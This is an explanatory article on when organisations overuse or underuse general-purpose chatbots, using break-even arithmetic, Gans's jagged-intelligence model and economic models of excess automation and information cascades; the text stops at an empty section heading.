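# Overuse of general-purpose chatbots in organisations: the evidence on applying AI to tasks where it adds little

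## What overuse means and how to tell whether a chatbot helps

A general-purpose chatbot is a language model, an AI system trained to predict text, that people use through a chat window or their office software. They can ask it for almost anything, such as a summary, a contract clause, a spreadsheet formula or a reply to an angry customer. ChatGPT, released by OpenAI in late 2022, is the best-known example. Many organisations now give chatbots to all their staff, and some require staff to use them. Critics worry that much of this use saves no time, lowers quality or costs more than it returns, and that nobody knows beforehand which uses will turn out this way. Others think organisations still use AI too little, and that people find the good uses by trying it widely.

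An organisation can buy a chatbot licence for every employee, or switch on the assistant already built into its email and word-processing software. It can use a chatbot to answer customers' questions about orders and refunds. It can also run agents, which are language models that carry out a chain of steps with little supervision, such as finding documents, extracting figures from them and filing the result.

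A firm decides what payroll software is for when it buys it, but a general-purpose chatbot will attempt whatever someone types. It will draft a board paper or check a tax rule, and it returns fluent prose whether or not the answer is any good. Each employee therefore has to judge, many times a day, whether a task suits the tool, and trying it once more takes almost no effort. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and academics whom OpenAI paid, classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations, sent about six months after each organisation adopted the company-wide version of ChatGPT. No single use dominated. More than half of active users wrote documentation with it in a given week, nearly half did technical digital work, and the messages also covered a wide range of uses outside the main categories. Employers have mostly not provided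 guidance to help employees choose. On Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracking page for August 2026, 49% of US employees say their organisation has integrated AI, but only 26% say it has communicated a clear plan for doing so.

Current models do some office tasks almost perfectly and fail most attempts at others. In an experiment on short financial briefs in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors in 140 of them. On the professional spreadsheets in *GDP.xlsx* (2026), the best of 20 model configurations available in September, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts, 28 points more than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. The median configuration passed 19.3%. According to Census Bureau figures reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 25.0% of US establishments use AI. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the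 share was about 41% by October, according to a chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). Gallup found that 16% of US employees use AI daily and 53% use it at least a few times a year.

### Overuse and underuse

Overuse means using a chatbot for a task where the combined drawbacks, including expense, checking and errors, outweigh the benefit over the best alternative. This comparison is easy to skip, but without it almost any tool looks useful. The alternative may be a person working unaided, ordinary software such as a spreadsheet formula, a specialised model built for one job, or leaving the task undone. In ITPro's *IT leaders need to stop ‘pushing AI for the sake of AI’*, Roger Lee of the software vendor Appian argues that a fixed business rule is sometimes the right choice for a decision with a definite yes or no answer, and that agents suit work such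 as researching an insurance claim. Lee's employer has a product to sell, but his reasoning is sound enough, because a tested rule gives the same answer every time and costs next to nothing to run.

A use can fail this comparison in four ways, and they often overlap. The plainest is that it saves no time, because writing the request and reading the answer take as long as the job. Or the work arrives sooner and is worse, as happened to consultants in a well-known experiment on a task just beyond what the model did well. (Researchers call the uneven boundary between what AI does well and badly the jagged frontier, because it does not follow how hard tasks look to people.)

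A chatbot can also save one person time by leaving work for someone else. Lijo imagines two analysts using the same model on a brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other likes the draft, doesn't check it and finishes in six. Lijo counts the twenty-eight-minute difference as work left for whoever finds the mistakes. Companies can shift work to their customers in the same way. Michigan Public's *10 reasons why AI may be overrated* (2024) gives the example of customer-service bots that leave callers with more of the work, and links them to what the economist Daron Acemoglu calls so-so automation, which replaces workers without raising productivity much.

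Chatbots can also add work that nobody needed. In one of Lijo's tests, a second AI model reviewed every line of 20 briefs from the first and made no corrections, because none were needed. The pair cost 2.2 times as much as the stronger model working alone and took 3.2 times as long. Timing each step would not have revealed this waste, since each step ran quickly. Nor would it reveal the waste in a longer report or an extra slide deck that exists because producing it has become easy.

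Underuse means not using a chatbot on a task where it would have been worth using. It is harder to notice than overuse because it produces no invoice and no visible error. The best hint of its size comes from a summer 2026 survey of 38,375 US adults, reported in *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026). It found that 55% of workers do not use AI regularly, while 9% say it saves them eight or more hours a week. That 9% accounts for over half of all the hours saved. If even some of the workers who don't use AI regularly have similar jobs, they are missing out on large time savings. But the hours are the workers' own estimates, and those who save the most may do work that suits the tool. An organisation can easily overuse and underuse chatbots at the same time, for example if its marketing staff generate reports nobody reads while its analysts clean data by hand.

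### A break-even calculation

Whether a particular use pays is partly arithmetic. Let H be the minutes a person needs to do the task unaided, P the minutes spent on prompting, V the minutes spent on checking, and q the share of outputs so poor that the person has to do the whole task again. Then, on average:

minutes saved = H − (P + V + q × H)

In an illustrative case, a task takes 30 minutes without a chatbot. With one, it takes 5 minutes of prompting and 8 of checking, and 25% of outputs need a full redo. Redoing adds 7.5 minutes on average, so the assisted task takes 20.5 minutes and the chatbot saves 9.5 minutes. If 60% of outputs need redoing, the total rises to 31 minutes, which is 1 minute longer than working without the chatbot. The saving disappears when the failure rate reaches about 57%, so a chatbot can fail fairly often on this task and still save time. On a 10-minute task with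 the same prompting and checking times, it would lose time even if every output were perfect.

These sums leave out mistakes that get past the check. If time is worth $1 a minute, the first case gains $9.50. But if the chatbot also adds a 1% chance of an unnoticed error that costs $1,000 to fix, the expected loss is $10, which is more than the gain. All these numbers are invented, but the pattern matters for real work because nobody will notice a 1% error rate by using the tool for a week. Lijo instead computes the break-even defect cost, which is the minutes saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. Only extra errors count because people make mistakes too, and a tool that catches more errors than it adds has a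 further benefit.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, applies a version of the formula to measured inputs. Experts compared the work of models and professionals on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. A task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109. GPT-4o generated its attempts 327 times faster than the professionals worked, but graders preferred its work only 12.5% of the time. An expert who tried it once on each task, reviewed the result and redid the failures would therefore have worked at 0.87 times the normal speed. With GPT-5, which won 39.0% of comparisons, the expert would have been 1.12 times as fast. Both models and their win rates are long out of date, but review time would limit the gain from a better model too. If an expert still spends 109 minutes reviewing each output, even an instant and flawless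 model cannot make this workflow more than about 3.7 times faster.

Treating every losing output as a full redo understates the gain from using the model, because many would need only a small repair. Lijo let the work needed for a repair vary from none to a full redo and put GPT-5's gain between 1.12 and 3.56 times. But the calculation also omits the damage from catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, which overstates the gain. It also leaves out time spent on prompting, since the model received a full written brief. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the briefs to 42% of their length, so time saved on prompting can be lost to repairs.

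Time savings are easiest to overstate when employees skip checking. In the 30-minute example, an employee who skips the check finishes in 5 minutes and appears to save 25, but a quarter of the outputs go out unfit for use. Assuming a proper check would have caught them all, skipping it is the better choice only if each bad output takes up less than 62 minutes of the organisation's time. How much people check depends on how likely they think the model is to be right on the task at hand (its local reliability). Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, with wrong figures planted in 30% of the drafts. When told the true rate, the reviewer looked things up every time and no wrong figures got through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer was a language model with its costs written into its instructions,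 so the result is at most suggestive about people.

### Where the worry comes from

In the summer of 2024, when a Census study found that only about 5% of US businesses were using AI, the radio journalist Greg Rosalsky asked the MIT economist Acemoglu whether generative AI would revolutionise the economy within a decade. Acemoglu said definitely not, unless one counted "a lot of companies over-investing in generative AI and then regretting it" (Michigan Public). In *Markets have overestimated AI-driven productivity gains, says MIT economist* (2024), Acemoglu argued that journalists, consultants and technology experts were telling executives that anyone who did not invest massively was falling behind, and that firms rushing to automate everything would automate processes they should have left alone. Productivity gains from any technology also require reorganisation and training, and a rush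 leaves little time for either.

This forecast came with an estimate that AI would meaningfully affect about 4.6% of tasks in the US economy within ten years. Acemoglu conceded that better models could overturn it, and models have improved a great deal since, so the figure deserves little weight now. The argument about haste does not depend on the figure, because a firm can over-invest in a good technology as easily as in a poor one.

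By 2026 some heavy adopters were reconsidering their use of AI. ITPro reports that Accenture, the consulting firm, told staff to stop using AI for unnecessary tasks as costs surged. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), nine in ten of the executives surveyed reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firms over three years. That could be a sign of overuse, but it could equally result from light use, since the executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

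### What each kind of evidence can show

An economic model can show that certain incentives or gaps in knowledge would lead to overuse, but finding out whether offices meet those conditions requires data.

Controlled experiments come closest to measuring what would have happened without the tool. Experimenters randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks, so a difference in results reflects the tool's average effect. That average gives a manager little help in deciding which uses to stop, because it doesn't show which tasks AI helped with. In an early-2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers took about 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. Lijo reanalysed the data and found them compatible with AI having helped on 3% of the tasks or on 82% of them. Experimental results also go out of date quickly because newer models replace the ones tested.

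Office trials are more realistic because ordinary staff use the tool for their usual work. They provide weaker evidence when they have no comparison group or rely on participants' estimates of how much time they saved. Such estimates can be far off. Programmers in METR's study misjudged the tool's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

Surveys have the same problem when they measure benefits. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work, while most report no change in mental effort. These answers are good evidence of how people experience the tools but poor evidence of hours saved. Surveys are better at measuring how common something is, though the result depends on who is asked. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports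 that about 18% of firms and about 41% of individuals were using AI for work in late 2025. MIT News quotes Acemoglu's complaint that one such survey did not separate productive uses from "occasional/frivolous" ones.

Company records provide exact counts of AI use instead of relying on people's memory. They usually count tokens, the units of text (about three quarters of a word each) that vendors use to measure and bill AI use. Chatterji and colleagues found that output tokens among ChatGPT's enterprise customers grew roughly sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, but this count doesn't show whether anyone read the output. Records are more useful for identifying overuse when a company can link them to finished work, or when usage shifts in response to a change in the company's rules.

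Case reports show that chatbot deployments can fail, and often how they fail. We cannot estimate the failure rate from them, because public reversals are more likely to be reported than deployments that work.

Only tests before deployment provide evidence in time to prevent a bad use, and an organisation can run them on its own documents. Public benchmarks are a rougher guide. GDPval, for instance, leaves out tasks that need proprietary software, extensive tacit knowledge or communication with other people. Even a test on the right material needs to be larger than most people would guess. Lijo's 140 error-free briefs show only that the error rate is below 2.1%, at 95% confidence. If a missed error takes ten hours to put right and finding one takes about five minutes, Lijo calculates that an organisation would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors before it could justify no longer checking.

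## An economic model of why useful tasks are hard to identify in advance

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that a chatbot's average score does not show how well it will do on a particular task. If so, an organisation cannot use that score to replace much of this testing. In the model, a user knows how good a chatbot is on average but not which tasks it does well. Even a careful user with realistic expectations of AI can therefore lose by using the chatbot too much or too little. The argument is theoretical and uses no data.

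### Known tasks and the gaps between them

Gans places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has a correct answer, which for simplicity is a number. The chatbot has the right answer for some tasks scattered along the line and must estimate the rest. Neighbouring tasks have similar answers, but the answers vary along the line in a random pattern called Brownian motion. The further apart two tasks are, the less one answer reveals about the other.

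Suppose the chatbot has the right answers at points a and b, and someone asks about a task x between them. Its best guess lies on the straight line joining the two known answers. The expected squared error of that guess is:

error = (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a)

The error is zero at either end of a gap between known tasks and largest in the middle, where it reaches 0.5 in a gap 2 units long and 2 in a gap 8 units long. Averaged over the gap, it is one-sixth of the gap's length. The user cannot tell how far away the nearest known task is.

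Using the chatbot gives the user a payoff of 1 − error/q, while the best alternative gives 0. Here q is the user's tolerance for error, the level of error at which the chatbot and the alternative are equally good. It equals the extra value of a correct answer over the alternative, divided by the cost of each unit of error. If a correct answer is worth $10, the alternative is worth $4 and each unit of error costs $12, then q is 0.5. Tolerance is high for brainstorming product names and low for giving tax advice. It is also higher when answers are easy to check, because checking reduces the cost of each error.

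### Why the average gap misleads

Gans explains the central result with a bridge whose pylons are the known tasks. The planks between the pylons sag more on longer spans. The spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, so an engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. But a walker spends 20% of the journey on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under the walker is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the walker's limit is 6 metres, the engineer would wrongly judge the bridge safe. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A randomly chosen point is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one because long gaps take up more room.

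The same arithmetic gives the threshold for using a chatbot blind, meaning without being able to see the gaps. Let λ be the density of known tasks, so that the average gap is 1/λ. If the known tasks lie at random, the distance from any new task to the next known one on its right averages 1/λ, and so does the distance on its left. The gap around the new task therefore averages 2/λ, twice the ordinary average. One-sixth of that is an expected error of 1/(3λ), where the ordinary average gap would have suggested 1/(6λ). A blind user has to use the chatbot for everything or for nothing, and using it for everything pays only if:

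q ≥ 1/(3λ)

The factor of two comes from the random scatter. For other patterns, the gap a user experiences is, on average, 1 + CV² times the mean gap, where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. On the bridge CV is 0.6, which again gives 1.36 × 5 = 6.8 metres. Perfectly even spacing would remove the paradox, and a few enormous gaps could make it far worse. The paradox also matters more when large errors do disproportionate damage. If the damage grows with the square of the error, the ordinary average understates it threefold under random scatter.

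A company could repeat the engineer's mistake by testing a chatbot on one task from each area of its work and weighting the areas equally. If staff spend most of their time in the areas the chatbot handles worst, it will perform worse in daily use than it did in the test.

### Overuse and underuse in the same model

A user who can see the error on each task, whom Gans calls calibrated, can decide task by task and relies on the chatbot only where the error is below q. The table compares the two users for a tolerance of q = 0.25, with values calculated from Gans's formulas. A payoff of 1 would mean a perfect answer every time.

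| Density of known tasks (λ) | Average error | Payoff per task, blind use | Payoff per task, calibrated use | Share of tasks where use loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.26 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 4% |

At a density of 1, a manager who goes by the ordinary average gap expects an error of 0.17 and a payoff of +0.33. The manager tells staff to use the chatbot for everything, and they lose 0.33 per task. A more careful manager works out the true average and bans the chatbot, which avoids the loss but gives up the gains on the half of tasks where it would have helped. Neither decision is foolish given the information available. At a density of 2, using the chatbot for everything produces a net gain, but more than a fifth of tasks would still go better without it. A rollout can therefore be profitable on average and still include overuse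 that nobody would see from the total alone.

### What changes when the chatbot improves

Gans models a better chatbot as one whose known tasks are closer together. If the engineer doubles the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the journey on the longer ones. The chatbot's errors likewise get smaller but stay just as uneven relative to one another. Gans offers this as a reason surprising failures persist as benchmark scores rise.

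In the table, the share of tasks on which using the chatbot leaves the user worse off falls from 50% to 4% as the density quadruples, because the errors shrink while the user's tolerance stays fixed. Surprising failures would remain as common as before only if people responded to better chatbots by giving them riskier work. They may well do so, but the model does not establish that they would.

Evidence from office-type work fits a pattern of broad improvement. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers across more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found little sign of abrupt jumps confined to narrow groups of tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI success rates rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. These figures don't show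 whether the relative gaps between tasks stayed constant, since performance can improve on almost every task while those gaps widen or narrow.

Improvement helps only if users find out about it. Most get no reliable signal of where a chatbot works, so they learn by trying tasks and checking the results. Gans treats this as filling in a map, where each test reveals the chatbot's reliability at one spot and, less certainly, nearby. The pace depends on how many features of a task affect reliability. For a moderately rough map and a user who always tests where they are least sure, Gans's formulas imply that halving the upper limit on remaining uncertainty takes about four times as many tests when two features matter, and about 64 times as many when ten do. People could therefore learn quickly where a chatbot works on a standard form, but slowly where it works on open-ended requests. Gans calls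 this a speed limit on learning, but the theorem only limits how much uncertainty can remain and doesn't rule out faster learning.

Cautious users may stop learning what a chatbot can do. Suppose staff stop using one for contract summaries in March because it makes too many mistakes, and an upgrade fixes the problem in June. If they can't learn anything about contracts from their other uses, and they only try tasks they already trust, they will never discover the improvement. Gans calls this the abstention trap. It does not apply to tasks similar to those staff already give the chatbot, because success with those makes staff more willing to try similar work. The argument also assumes that upgrades never make the chatbot worse at any task. If they sometimes do, staff can't rely on their old list of safe uses either.

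### How well the assumptions hold

The assumption that gaps are scattered at random is unrealistic, but the inspection paradox does not depend on it, since any uneven spacing produces some version of the effect. The assumption matters more for whether users can predict the gaps. The Irish Times' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (2026) quotes Gans saying that "the problems can come from anywhere". But it also explains that reinforcement learning, a common training method, works well in mathematics and programming, where a developer can define a right answer, and less well in creative writing or philosophy. A manager who knew only that could make some sensible guesses about where the gaps are.

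Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, made much more precise predictions. They rated 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or specialist knowledge each one required, and used the ratings to predict which questions 15 language models would get right. Their predictions beat those of rival methods, especially on new kinds of task. They agree with Gans that an average score is a poor guide to performance on a single question, but their results suggest that much of the unevenness is not random. Predicting it still takes detailed work, because a label such as "good at finance" would be too coarse to be useful. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that performance varied widely even between prediction tasks built from the same dataset,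 and that expertise in a subject did not explain the differences.

The direction of the bias also depends on the assumption that people's tasks fall evenly along the line, whatever the chatbot is good at. Developers have good reason to train their products on the requests customers make most often, and users tend to drop tasks that keep going wrong. Both would concentrate use on tasks the chatbot handles well, and a test that weights every area equally could then make the chatbot look worse than it is in use. A retitled version of the paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), handles this better, stating that losses in use exceed losses on a benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation uses the system for most are the ones it handles worst. Whether this is true has to be checked in each office, since the answer could differ between two departments using the same chatbot.

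Gans's blind user also knows the average error and their own tolerance for it. Few real users know either, and experiments show that people often misjudge where AI works. They could ask the chatbot how confident it is, but the answer may not help much. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that language models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. In an extreme case, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. Its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, and it succeeded on 10.3%. Open research problems are very different from office work, and selecting problems by the model's own high ratings would exaggerate any overconfidence.

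A confidence score can be too high on every task and still be useful, provided it is higher on the tasks the model gets right. The 2025 study of prediction tasks found that, in many cases, models were more accurate when they gave more extreme probabilities, even though those probabilities were poorly calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that two were better calibrated than the human tester. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better. Most users are therefore probably somewhere between blind and calibrated, and buying a stronger model won't necessarily move them closer to calibrated.

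For current models, the most important assumption is probably that there is no easy check. When a check is quick, as when a programmer can run code against a set of tests, the gaps do little harm and almost any task is worth trying. But if checking takes as long as doing the job, the user is relying on the chatbot almost blindly. Gans shows that a check revealing local reliability beats blind use if it costs less than the losses it prevents, which are about 0.60 per task in the first row of the table. But the organisation could also do without the chatbot, so in that row a check is not worthwhile if it costs more than 0.26. Compared with the better of blind use and no use, checking is most valuable when the chatbot is just good enough for blind use to break even.

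Even when checking AI output is worthwhile, workers may not do it. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), workers decide for themselves how much to check. In one illustrative setting, the AI succeeds on 65% of tasks and the worker on 75%, and the organisation loses almost twice as much from a failure as the worker does. By the paper's formulas, handing a task to the AI without checking the result leaves the organisation worse off, however much effort it saves, but benefits a worker who finds the task laborious. The worker in this example is rational and knows the AI's success rate, so better information would not solve the problem.

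Many current chatbots can also use extra computing time on a difficult question, which weakens the claim that relative unevenness never changes. Gans models the extra reasoning as a second, imperfect estimate of the answer, which limits the error however long the gap is. For example, a second estimate with an error of 0.5 reduces the error in the middle of an 8-unit gap from 2 to 0.4 and in the middle of a 2-unit gap from 0.5 to 0.25, so the ratio between the two falls from 4 to 1.6.

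### What data would test the theory

An organisation with records of its chatbot use could test the inspection paradox by having experts grade a random sample of real tasks, then comparing the error rate with an average that weights each category of task equally. If Gans's original model is right, the error rate on real tasks should usually be higher. If it is the same or lower across many organisations, the paradox is a poor explanation for disappointing rollouts.

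The formulas imply that the standard deviation of error across tasks stays at about 0.9 times the average error, however good the chatbot becomes. To test this, researchers would need to grade successive models on the same large set of tasks and divide the spread of each model's errors by their average. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a similar measure. It compares a model with people on each task and uses the spread of the results as an index of jaggedness. In a worked example, the index fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, mostly because the newer model had caught up in visual reasoning. This is not a fair test of the formulas, because the example uses only two tasks and the index measures absolute spread, which Gans also expects to shrink.

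Experiments could test the claims about users. An employer could give a randomly chosen half of its staff a guide to where the chatbot does well, based on graded examples of their own work. The theory predicts that this group would use the chatbot less on some tasks and more on others, and would gain most where using it without knowing which tasks suit it roughly breaks even. After an upgrade, the employer could ask another random group to retry tasks they had abandoned. If the chatbot now handled many of those tasks well, but few colleagues outside the group had retried them unprompted, that would show the abstention trap exists in that office.

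## Economic models of why organisations may use AI more than pays

Gans's user goes wrong because they lack information. But people can also overuse an AI system when they know what it does well, usually because whoever decides to use it keeps the saving while someone else bears part of the harm. Economists have modelled several ways this could happen, some involving firms that replace workers and others involving staff who use chatbots.

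### So-so automation

A firm that can give a task to a worker or a machine has reason to pick the cheaper one, however small the difference. Suppose a support agent costs $5.00 per enquiry and a chatbot costs $4.80. The firm saves 4% by switching, and the agent loses the work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, analyse such choices in terms of two opposing effects. Automation takes tasks away from workers, which they call the displacement effect. It also lowers costs, so the firm can cut prices, sell more and hire people for the tasks it hasn't automated. This productivity effect would be large if the chatbot cost $1 per enquiry. At $4.80 the chatbot displaces just as many agents but creates almost no new demand for workers, so a mediocre technology can harm workers more than a much better one.

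Whether this counts as overuse depends on whose costs one includes. The chatbot in the example is profitable for the firm, which gains 20 cents per enquiry. Acemoglu's usual examples are self-checkout tills and automated phone menus. With self-checkout, customers do the work that paid employees used to do, according to Robohub's *study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*. If a caller spends three extra minutes on an enquiry, at 10 cents a minute, they lose 30 cents, which is more than the firm gains.

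Sometimes the firm loses too. MIT Sloan gives Acemoglu's example of Tesla, which tried to fully automate its California assembly plant and ran into delays and malfunctions. Elon Musk later admitted it was a mistake. A firm will usually abandon a use like that once it notices the loss, but it has no such reason to abandon one that saves it 4% and leaves its customers worse off.

Call centres are one of Acemoglu's standard examples of so-so AI, but firms can get much better results from AI there. A large study of customer-support agents found that an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average and by about 36% among novices. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) cite the study in *Position* against easy generalisations. The agents worked with the AI, so the study doesn't show that a chatbot could replace them equally well. Acemoglu would probably agree that better results are possible, since he complains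 in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024) that firms use AI too much for automation and too little for giving workers expertise and information.

The effect on wages is also less certain than the theory of so-so automation suggests. In the model from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), automation raises output per worker and wages if AI and labour complement each other, although a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital. In the same model, wages fall if AI is a perfect substitute for labour.

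### The AI layoff trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that firms can automate too much even when AI does every task as well as a person. Laid-off workers are also customers, and when they spend less, the firm that laid them off bears only part of the loss.

In the model, N identical firms sell the same product, and each chooses the fraction a of its tasks to automate. Automating a task eliminates one worker's job and saves the firm s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also reduces spending on the industry's product by ℓ, after accounting for any income the worker recovers from a new job or benefits. Tasks get harder to automate as the firm automates more of them, so the next one costs k × a to integrate.

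Because the firms share the market equally, a firm that automates one more task bears only ℓ/N of the lost spending. It continues until the saving no longer covers its share of that loss plus the integration cost:

s − ℓ/N − k × a = 0, so a = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms chose together to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole loss:

s − ℓ − k × a = 0, so a = (s − ℓ)/k

Subtracting the second level from the first gives the excess automation:

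excess = ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

A monopolist has no excess, because it bears the whole loss itself. The more rivals there are, the larger the excess becomes. (The formula applies when both levels lie between none of the tasks and all of them.)

In the paper's illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's product. If the wage is 1, then s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35. With seven firms and k equal to 1, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although combined profit would be highest at 35%. By the paper's profit formula, automating 65% adds 0.016 of a wage per task to each firm's profit, compared with 0.061 if every firm automated 35%. But if one firm stopped at 35% while its rivals automated 65%, its profit would be 0.029 lower than before anyone automated, so each firm does best by automating 65% even though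 it can foresee the result.

Better AI increases excess automation. When AI produces more per task than a person does, each firm expects automation to win sales from its rivals, but all the firms automate and these gains cancel out. Customers do get cheaper goods, and the paper's measure of surplus understates this benefit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that automating it imposes on the firm's rivals, which is 0.30 of a wage in the seven-firm example. A universal basic income would not change the incentive to automate.

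Much depends on whether the lost spending recovers. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, start from the same problem and find that AI produces a boom if the central bank keeps the economy at full employment. Firms invest to exploit the new technology, and workers' consumption eventually rises because the growth in output outweighs their smaller share of it. The central bank may not be able to maintain full employment alone. Full employment requires lower real wages at first, and since money wages adjust slowly, prices have to rise instead. Later, weak spending by workers could require interest rates below zero. Fornaro and Wolf therefore also suggest employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes.

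If displaced workers instead move into better-paid jobs, the model predicts too little automation, because each firm captures only part of the extra spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, given how displaced workers have fared in the past, but they concede that layoffs have not yet reached the scale their argument depends on. They also expect displaced workers to recover more of their income over time, as people retrain and new occupations appear, so the tax they propose should shrink. The model is relevant to customer-service bots and agents that firms buy to cut staff, but much less so to an employee drafting emails in ChatGPT, which displaces nobody.

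### Workers who are poor at checking

The same kind of conflict can arise inside a firm. In the model by Huang and colleagues, workers decide for themselves how much to check, and a more accurate AI can make some workers' output worse.

Suppose a worker succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand, with an effort cost of 1 per task, and is so bad at spotting AI errors that checking is pointless. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and bears 30% of the worker's effort cost. The worker's payoff from doing a task by hand is 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 1 = 3.5. The table uses the paper's formulas to compare this with using the AI's output unchecked.

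| AI success rate | Worker's payoff by hand | Worker's payoff from delegating | Worker's choice | Success rate of the work | Value to employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 3.5 | 3.1 | By hand | 75% | 7.2 |
| 70% | 3.5 | 3.8 | Delegate | 70% | 6.2 |
| 80% | 3.5 | 5.2 | Delegate | 80% | 8.8 |

When the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the worker stops doing the task by hand and the quality of the work drops. Using the AI harms the employer when its success rate is between about 68% and 74%. Below that range the worker still prefers to do the task by hand, and above it the employer gains too. A colleague who catches half the AI's errors and redoes those tasks would reach a 78% success rate even with the weakest AI in the table.

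Huang and colleagues show how an institution could estimate such a model from its records, using data on a clinician who read 38 X-ray cases. The clinician got every finding right in 44.7% of cases when working alone and in 39.5% with AI, but the work took about a third less time with AI. This is the pattern the model describes, but the difference in accuracy is two cases, and the researchers offer the example only as an illustration.

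The model treats each task as a one-off, whereas employees work for the same manager for years and can lose their reputation. If the worker lost 12 from a failure instead of 6, they would gain nothing by delegating to the 70% AI. An employer might therefore solve the problem by holding people responsible for what they submit, or by rewarding checks it can observe. In the paper's simulations, rewards for checking reduce the range of workers whose quality falls, while a fixed bonus for success helps with some workers and leaves the institution worse off with others. Accountability also depends on someone finding the errors, since a worker loses little from a failure that nobody traces.

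### Copying other firms

A firm that is unsure whether AI will pay can look at what other firms have done. This is sensible for each firm, but it can lead a whole industry to the wrong decision through what economists call an information cascade. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the theory in 1992, as did Abhijit Banerjee independently. Suppose a tool is equally likely to be good for every firm or bad for every firm. Each firm runs a private test that gives the right answer two times in three. The firms then decide in turn whether to adopt the tool, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the test results behind them.

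The first firm follows its own test. The second does too, on the assumption that a firm facing evenly balanced evidence goes with its own result. Suppose both adopt. The third firm can infer that both tests were positive. A positive test is twice as likely for a good tool as for a bad one, so each doubles the odds that the tool is good. The third firm's own test is negative, which halves them:

odds that the tool is good = 2 × 2 × 1/2 = 2 to 1

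The third firm adopts even though its own test was negative. It would also have adopted after a positive test, so the fourth firm learns nothing from its decision and faces the same odds. Every later firm adopts too, however many of their tests are negative.

If the tool is bad, the first two tests are both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. They disagree with probability 4/9, in which case the odds return to even and the next two firms start afresh. Allowing for these restarts, all but the earliest firms end up adopting a bad tool one time in five. A hundred firms that pooled their test results would almost certainly have recognised that the tool was bad. By the same arithmetic, an industry will reject a good tool just as often, so cascades explain underuse as much as overuse.

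These runs of adoption are also fragile, because each depends on only two tests, however many firms have joined. One credible public trial with a negative result, even if it were no more accurate than a firm's own test, would bring a doubtful firm's odds back to even, and the firm would follow its own evidence again. Firms also differ, so a careful manager should give less weight to another company's adoption than the model assumes. A run of mistaken adoption should last longest where firms announce that they have adopted AI but say little about the results.

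Managers may copy one another without believing that the tool works. In the theory of management fashion, which Eric Abrahamson developed in the 1990s, they adopt new techniques partly to look rational and up to date. When a board keeps asking about AI, a manager benefits from having a rollout to report, whatever it achieves. Better evidence can quickly end an information cascade, in which managers copy others because they assume those others know more. A fashion can persist despite that evidence for as long as having an AI programme impresses people. The rush into AI that Acemoglu complained of in 2024 would fit either explanation.

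### Rewarding use

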